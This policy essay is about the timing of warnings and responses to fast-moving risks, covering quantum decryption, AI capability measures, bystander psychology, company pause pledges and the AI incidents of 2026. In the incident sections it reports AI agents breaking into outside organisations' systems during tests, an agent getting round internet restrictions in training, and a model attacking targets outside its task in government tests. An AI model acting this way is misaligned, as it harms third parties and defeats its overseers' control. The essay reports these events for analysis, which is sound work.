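Nobody knows z, but researchers can estimate how large the machine must be. They measure its size in physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of a computer's bits. Physical qubits are so prone to error that it takes many of them to make one reliable qubit. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a very common form of encryption, would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) cut the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week, under much the same hardware assumptions.

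Two estimates from 2026 are lower still. *The Pinnacle Architecture*, from the Australian company Iceberg Quantum, describes a design that would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits. The design needs links between distant qubits, which are harder to build than the simple grid Gidney assumed, so its figure is not directly comparable to his. In March, Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break elliptic-curve encryption, another common type, within minutes. They withheld the details and published a mathematical proof that their method existed. Google's Willow chip of 2024 had 105 qubits, so a large gap remains, but researchers have been narrowing it by building larger chips and reducing the number of qubits needed.

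A public demonstration on a shorter key would be a strong signal, but it might not leave much time. The number of steps in Shor's method grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about eight times as many steps as breaking a 1,024-bit one. It would also take about twice as many reliable qubits. A government that built such a machine first might also keep it secret.

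Governments have therefore set deadlines without waiting for a demonstration.

| Body | First steps | Final date for the change |
|---|---|---|
| US standards agency NIST (draft, 2024) | Discourage the most common key sizes after 2030 | Disallow the old methods after 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (2025) | Plan by 2028; change the most important systems by 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union roadmap (2025) | Start by the end of 2026; change high-risk systems by the end of 2030 | 2035, for as many systems as feasible |
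| Google (2026) | | 2029 |

The move to quantum-resistant cryptography shows how long a response can take. NIST invited proposals for new methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. If everyone finishes switching by 2035, the move will have taken 19 years from the invitation and 41 from Shor's proof. Even if a quantum computer that can break the old encryption doesn't arrive until 2041, a 2035 deadline is too late to protect all of the hospital's records.

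Moving too early is also risky. SIKE, one of the new methods that NIST was considering, had survived years of study when two researchers broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. An organisation that had relied on SIKE alone would have been less safe than before. Many engineers therefore run an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. This takes some extra computing time, but it lets organisations begin before they know which method will last.

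### What fast growth does to an alarm

When an indicator of danger grows exponentially, the agency can calculate how early its alarm has to be. During the response time, the indicator grows by a factor of

2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If an early-warning indicator doubles every four months and a law takes two years to come into force, the indicator will double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase. An agency must therefore set the alarm at 1/64 of the dangerous level. If the indicator doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold over the same two years.

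| Response time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 2 years | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 years | 4,096 | 116 | 16 |

Two years is a realistic response time for a law on AI. California's SB 53 took effect 23 months after legislators introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, takes effect in January 2027, 22 months later. The European Union has been slower. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first of the main duties for high-risk systems are now due to start in December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

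A mistake about the growth rate matters a great deal. If the agency assumes a doubling time of seven months and sets the alarm at 1/11 of the dangerous level, but the indicator doubles every four months, the indicator will reach the dangerous level less than 14 months after the alarm, about ten months before the law takes effect. A mistake about the dangerous level matters less. If the true level is a quarter of what the agency thought, the indicator will reach it two doublings sooner, which is eight months at the four-month rate.

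An alarm set at 1/64 of the dangerous level is also a weak signal, because growth may stop. If each further doubling has a 90% chance of happening, only 53% of the indicators that set off the alarm will double six more times and reach the dangerous level. If the agency could respond in six months, it could set the alarm at 1/2.8 of that level, and 85% of the alarms would be right. Standing powers to act quickly therefore reduce false alarms as well as misses.

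### AI measures and their ceilings

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, publishes an indicator of this kind. It estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew 61-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months.

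The estimated doubling time depends on the years included. METR found about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% correction delays the estimated date of reaching any given level by little more than a month.

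Suppose a government decided that models able to do a month's work, or 160 hours, would need strict controls. This level is only an example, not one METR proposes. If a law took two years and the doubling time were four months, the warning would have to come at 2.5 hours, a level GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025. If the doubling time were seven months, the warning would have to come at about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was a little below that at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, was above it at 16 hours or more.

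METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. Going from 16 hours to 160 takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate. A government that waited for a clear reading close to 160 hours would stop getting reliable measurements about a year before the danger, but it would need two years to respond.

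Raising the ceiling is expensive because people have to do the long tasks to time them. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 160 hours each and paid three people to do each one, it would need 24,000 hours of skilled work, about 12 working years. METR could estimate the times instead, but its readings would be less certain.

Other tests have reached their ceilings quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can show that a model has passed some level of skill, but not by how much, or how much better the next model will be.

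Companies' own danger levels leave little time too. OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" level for models that could remove existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, and a "Critical" level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) records the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first at the Critical level, on 1 September, just under seven months later.

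A legislature that started work on the day of the first High designation would have had a law in February 2028, 17 months after the first Critical designation. A company can restrict access to a model in days, so the High level may still be a useful trigger for measures that a company or regulator has already prepared. The seven-month gap between the designations is only one case, though, and both dates depend on when OpenAI made its decisions. OpenAI treated the February model as High as a precaution, without firm proof that it had reached that level, so the time between reaching the two capability levels may have been shorter.

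### Evidence of slower change

Faster progress on tests does not always mean faster change outside them. METR's tasks are mostly tidy software problems with clear measures of success, while much real work is messier and harder to measure. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of delay in most industries, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new tool.

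AI is also spreading among businesses much more slowly than time horizons are growing. The share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate the share doubles in a little over two years, so it would grow only about 1.8-fold in the time a legislature takes to pass a law. For harms that depend on how many firms use AI, such as some job losses, a government could therefore set its alarm at just over half the dangerous level.

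This is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only one capable model and does not have to wait for thousands of firms to reorganise. The lead time depends on the harm as well as the technology, so a single rule about when to act on AI would be too slow for some harms or too hasty for others.

Many experts also expect general progress to be slower than the recent trend implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts who expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work this century. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. An agency could reasonably plan for both rates by setting alarms for the faster one, but attaching only cheap, reversible measures to them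 until it sees that growth continue.

### When strong evidence does come in time

Waiting for strong evidence works best when harm follows exposure quickly, someone is already counting cases, and people can stop using the product at once. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, met all three conditions. In trials before its approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been due to chance. US regulators approved the vaccine in August 1998, listed the blockage as a possible side effect and asked for monitoring.

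By July 1999, doctors had sent 15 reports of the blockage to the national system for vaccine side effects. Most cases had appeared within a week or two of vaccination. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The suspension came less than a year after approval, so most American infants had never received the vaccine.

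Regulators did not have to ban RotaShield because of the cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in its trials. If those cases had been due to chance, a ban would have denied children the vaccine's benefits for no reason. The danger became visible quickly only because a national system was already pooling reports, since a doctor who vaccinated a few hundred infants would probably never have seen a case.

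## Whether decision-makers act on warnings

A timely warning is useful only if someone responds to it. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley filled a room with smoke and showed that people can notice a warning and still do nothing.

### The smoke-filled room

Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent in the wall and watched for up to six minutes while it filled the room.

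| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student with two actors | 1 of 10 students |

A Macmillan textbook describes how the actors looked up briefly at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

If three students each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, all three would stay silent only 1.6% of the time, so about 98% of groups should have reported it. For only 38% of groups to report it, each student's chance would have to fall to about 15%.

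Psychologists have several explanations for why bystanders fail to act. People may take other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, or they may be afraid of looking foolish. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* adds that each person may expect someone else to act. The remedy depends on the explanation. If an agency's staff are reassured by each other's calm, it could ask each of them for a written opinion before they meet. If they all expect someone else to act, it needs a named person in charge.

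The experiment was small, and it may not apply to obvious danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that found no such effect in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others sometimes made people more likely to step in. In security camera footage of public violence from three countries, someone intervened in about nine out of ten incidents. The smoke was ambiguous, so the experiment is probably better evidence of how people respond to weak signals than to strong ones.

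### Whether AI can have a fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the experiment to AI that could match people at most mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people leave when they hear the alarm and hesitate when they see the smoke. He concludes that they hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that an alarm removes this fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

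Yudkowsky expects no event to do the same for advanced AI, partly because even leading experts can't tell how close a breakthrough is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

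People can also explain away each advance, because the impressive tasks that computers master first tend to be easier than anyone thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned a little about progress in AI, but also that chess requires less general intelligence than many had assumed. A sceptic can say the same about the next task a computer masters. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that people who wait for a sign everyone accepts will start work on safety too late.

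The argument that people can dispute any sign is stronger than the examples about timing. Wright and Fermi are famous because their inventions arrived, and a list of surprising breakthroughs leaves out the "fifty years" forecasts that were right. Yudkowsky accepts that many such forecasts were right, but says the forecasters had no way to tell which ones would be.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious, but disagrees that it paralyses them until an alarm rings. Real alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace suspects that when people do leave a building, it is often because an authority will make trouble if they stay.

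She thinks concern usually builds from ambiguous evidence. A few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, others investigate, and the discussion grows. Her examples include the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, where governments or scientists took precautions without a single event that convinced everyone. She therefore advises people to judge the evidence as it comes and to take into account a general bias towards calm.

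People usually respond in the end, but that helps little if they respond too late, as they did with asbestos. Grace herself admits that the usual process doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge". So the practical disagreement is about whether concern grows faster than the danger.

She also points out that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone should do when it sounds. Writing a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't make anyone look frightened. A person can also say they aren't worried about the smoke but will leave if the alarm rings, which gives them a reason to leave other than fear.

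### Triggers

A trigger, or if-then commitment, applies this idea to governance. Someone sets an observable threshold in advance and promises a stated action if a technology crosses it. The promise needs an indicator to measure, a threshold, an action, someone to check, and a consequence for breaking it. The table compares the reactor inspections described earlier with promises by two AI companies.

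| Part | US reactor inspections | Anthropic's pledge before February 2026 | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Added probability of core damage | Tests of dangerous abilities | Tests of dangerous abilities |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 for a Red finding | Dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards | For example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems |
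| Action | A broad inspection, possibly a shutdown | Pause | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards (2025 version) |
| Who checks | A government regulator | Mainly the company | Mainly the company |
| Cost of a breach | The regulator can close the plant | Mainly lost trust | Mainly lost trust |

The last two rows are the weak points of the companies' promises. Suppose a pause would cost a company 100, and breaking its promise to pause would lose it trust worth 10. The company would do better to break the promise, or to rewrite it first, unless it faced a fine of more than 90. California's SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million from a large developer that violates its own published safety framework. That is far less than a long pause would cost, and the developer may still change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

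Since 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised a pause if the company's models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic changed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

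The argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its place to less careful rivals without making the world safer. Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), and the new condition gives critics good reason to see the change that way. If three companies are level, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however alarming its test results. The promise therefore does not apply in a close race, when each company is under the most pressure to take risks. A promise to pause if the others did too would have addressed the worry about rivals without this defect, although somebody would have to check that they had all stopped.

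OpenAI said that summer that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity risk. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* give most of the dates.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and paused internal work that did not meet tighter controls |
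| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Began releasing it to selected organisations |

In OpenAI's favour, it acted when it only suspected that the model had crossed the threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

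OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough, within 27 days of its first statement. Axios had reported in August that the company was also rewriting its safety rules. On 28 September, after the release had begun, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of an earlier version of the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). These results are a good reason to have outsiders check a model before its release, although they don't show how the released version behaves.

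The record covers only two companies over a few months. Anthropic apparently dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to pause. OpenAI's threshold did lead to a burdensome response, but the response lasted only weeks, and nobody outside the company could have extended it.

### The AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, it emerged that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed outside organisations' computers without authorisation while their developers were testing them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations since April in badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

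Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, wrote in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible for the incidents she describes. She added that the incidents were easy to dismiss because they did no consequential harm. These near misses show how people treat a fairly strong warning when very few victims demand a response.

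| Rung of effort | What followed, to early December 2026 | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research; a Senate hearing | No |
| Company pauses | Several at OpenAI and Anthropic, on some training and testing | No |
| Investigations | A Senate probe of OpenAI; a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe of several companies | The FTC probe was |
| Voluntary promises | The White House accord of 29 September | No |
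| Federal law | Many bills, none of them yet law | One of the main bills dates from June |
| State law | Reporting duties in California, and in New York from January 2027 | Yes |

The company pauses were the quickest response that required a sacrifice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Anthropic did this six months after weakening its promise to pause, which suggests that companies sometimes act without a preset trigger when an incident embarrasses them.

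Despite these pauses, another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

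Public investigations are harder to attribute to the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI because of the Hugging Face breach. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

Six chief executives signed the White House accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on steps such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Of the five parts of a trigger, it adds people who check, but no penalty for a company that ignores them.

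### Attention and effort

Attention to AI rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In a September poll, AP found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But people often worry about data centres because of electricity bills and water, so this figure overstates how many voted out of concern about dangerous AI.

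The federal government's effort had grown much less by December, although politicians were quick to propose laws. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a new bill on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In September, two House members from different parties introduced a bill for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside computer networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

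Crowell & Moring's survey of the bills shows that their sponsors would require very different signals before the government acted.

| Bill | What would have to happen first | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nothing more | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a safety agency exists |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | An emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |
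| AI Kill Switch Act | An AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents | An order to shut it down |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | An agent hacks somebody | Developers and operators can be liable |

The Kill Switch Act's emergency power would come into use only after a catastrophe, which is too late for irreversible harm. Its other main provision, a duty to keep the technical ability to shut a system down, would be useful earlier. The superintelligence ban needs no further signal, but one criterion in its definition is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which existing agents already demonstrated in July.

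Five months is a short time for a legislature, so it is too soon to say that Congress has ignored the warning. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the incidents. New York's law will have taken 22 months from introduction to taking effect. On the same timeline, the FRONTIER Act would come into force in April 2028.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that another representative was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. The incidents may have strengthened an existing measure, and a count of new laws would not show this.

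The government did act on AI chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about Chinese developers who rented restricted computing power through data centres abroad. The rule followed a scandal over chip exports to China and had little to do with AI agents. Officials could act quickly because they already had powers over exports and staff to use them.

One legislative effort followed a researcher's resignation more than a technical event. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a Semafor report that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill. Semafor's sources said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. Grace had suggested in 2021 that a public statement by a figure such as Stephen Hawking could work more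 like a fire alarm than a technical advance would, because someone else then takes responsibility for judging the danger.

The public debate of 2026 is partly evidence against Yudkowsky's explanation. Company heads, senators and well-known scientists now say openly that advanced AI could be disastrous, so fear of looking foolish can't be the main obstacle for them. The students in the smoke-filled room had nothing to lose by leaving, but even with a clearer alarm, AI companies that acted on it would lose revenue and perhaps their position, and governments would still worry about falling behind rivals.

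### When industries restrain themselves

Some scientists and companies have restrained themselves before governments made them. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) compared six attempts, mostly in biology. The two most successful were the 1975 Asilomar conference and a campaign by the physicist Leo Szilard in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. Szilard's campaign won more support as the war made the danger seem real. Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold a result about carbon, and the US National Academy of Sciences later organised a programme to screen papers. Self-governance failed in nanotechnology, where no event had made the danger vivid.

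Loke concludes that people are more likely to restrain themselves when an event has made the risk plausible. But in the successful cases, the fields were also small, respected scientists supported restraint, and journals could refuse papers. Six cases are too few to separate these causes, and Loke says the findings may not generalise.

Mirror life also suggests that decision-makers don't always need an event before they act. Scientists stopped trying to make mirror bacteria after a mostly theoretical warning, although they gave up little by stopping. The warning that led to Asilomar was also theoretical. A good argument may be enough to persuade a small field with modest commercial stakes, while a profitable industry may not act without both an event and a credible threat of regulation.

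AI in 2026 met some of these conditions. Only a few companies built the most advanced models, and many respected scientists supported restraint. In September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But far more money was at stake than for biologists in 1975, and the president opposed anything that might slow the industry.

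In Loke's cases, governments usually made the voluntary rules official later. This doesn't always make them stricter, since the US health department's guidance for companies that make DNA was weaker than either of the industry's own standards.

### Different readings of the same event

An event can make a risk vivid and still leave people disagreeing about it. Suppose two officials both start with a 2% estimate that AI agents are dangerous. One thinks a breach like the one in July is five times as likely if agents are dangerous than if they aren't, so her estimate rises to 9.3%. The other thinks any company testing hacking skills will eventually have such accidents, whether or not agents are dangerous in ordinary use, so his estimate stays at 2%. More news coverage of the same breach will not bring their estimates closer, but a good investigation of its causes might.

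People who agree that an event is alarming may still want opposite responses. Most Americans already knew something of Soviet advances when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, but the launch made those advances seem threatening. Within a year, Congress passed a law to fund science education. The response was fast and expensive, but it aimed to speed up American technology.

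After the 2026 incidents, an advocacy group called Irreplaceable campaigned to halt all development of the most advanced models, while Trump and several allies argued for faster development, partly because of competition with other countries. Parties were also divided internally. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley, a Republican, was at odds with much of his party when he called for new regulation at the Senate hearing.

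People do seem to interpret these incidents differently, but nobody has shown that they disagree more than they used to. Experts disagreed about CFCs and recombinant DNA too. In both cases, people who disagreed about the danger could still accept a cheap or temporary measure. This suggests that advocates do better to seek agreement on a first step than on how to interpret an event.

### Bodies that review weak signals

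Several people have proposed a permanent body whose job is to take warnings seriously. Easterly argues that before the 11 September 2001 attacks, US officials had many of the necessary warnings, including a memo about suspicious students at flight schools in Arizona, but did not combine them in a way that led anyone to act.

Combining signals can change whether agencies act on a danger. Suppose three agencies each receive one signal with a likelihood ratio of 3, and each acts only if it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. From an initial estimate of 2%, each agency alone reaches 5.8% and does nothing. If the signals are independent, combining them raises the estimate to about 36%. If all three come from the same rumour, the estimate stays at 5.8%, so whoever combines them must find out where each signal came from.

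Easterly wants the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true. They would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against, and send it to one White House official who could order more tests or convene an emergency response. She says none of this would require a new agency or law.

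This design addresses the smoke-room problem well. Members would not look foolish for raising a faint worry, because that would be their job. One named person would have to respond, and because the group would meet every week, nobody would have to decide whether a signal was alarming enough to call a meeting.

A council that looks for the most dangerous explanation will also raise false alarms. If harmless signals looked alarming in only 2% of weeks, the council would have about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm each year. That rate is acceptable if the usual response to an alarm is another test, but not if it is a shutdown. The council would also depend on companies with a stake in its conclusions, and outsiders could not check its classified assessments. A duty to report incidents and a published record of past warnings would help with both problems.

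A smaller body already exists in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find the cause and advise Congress. But a caucus cannot make a company hand over records or stop using a model.

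In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt the most advanced AI development before there is agreement to use them. They call this an "Off Switch". Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favour an eventual worldwide halt, but they argue that even people who doubt the danger should want governments to have the switch. It would shorten the response time after a warning, but it would be expensive and give governments a great deal of control over computing, so a sceptic could reasonably object to building it. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would be a much cheaper start, although it would cover only companies within reach of American law.
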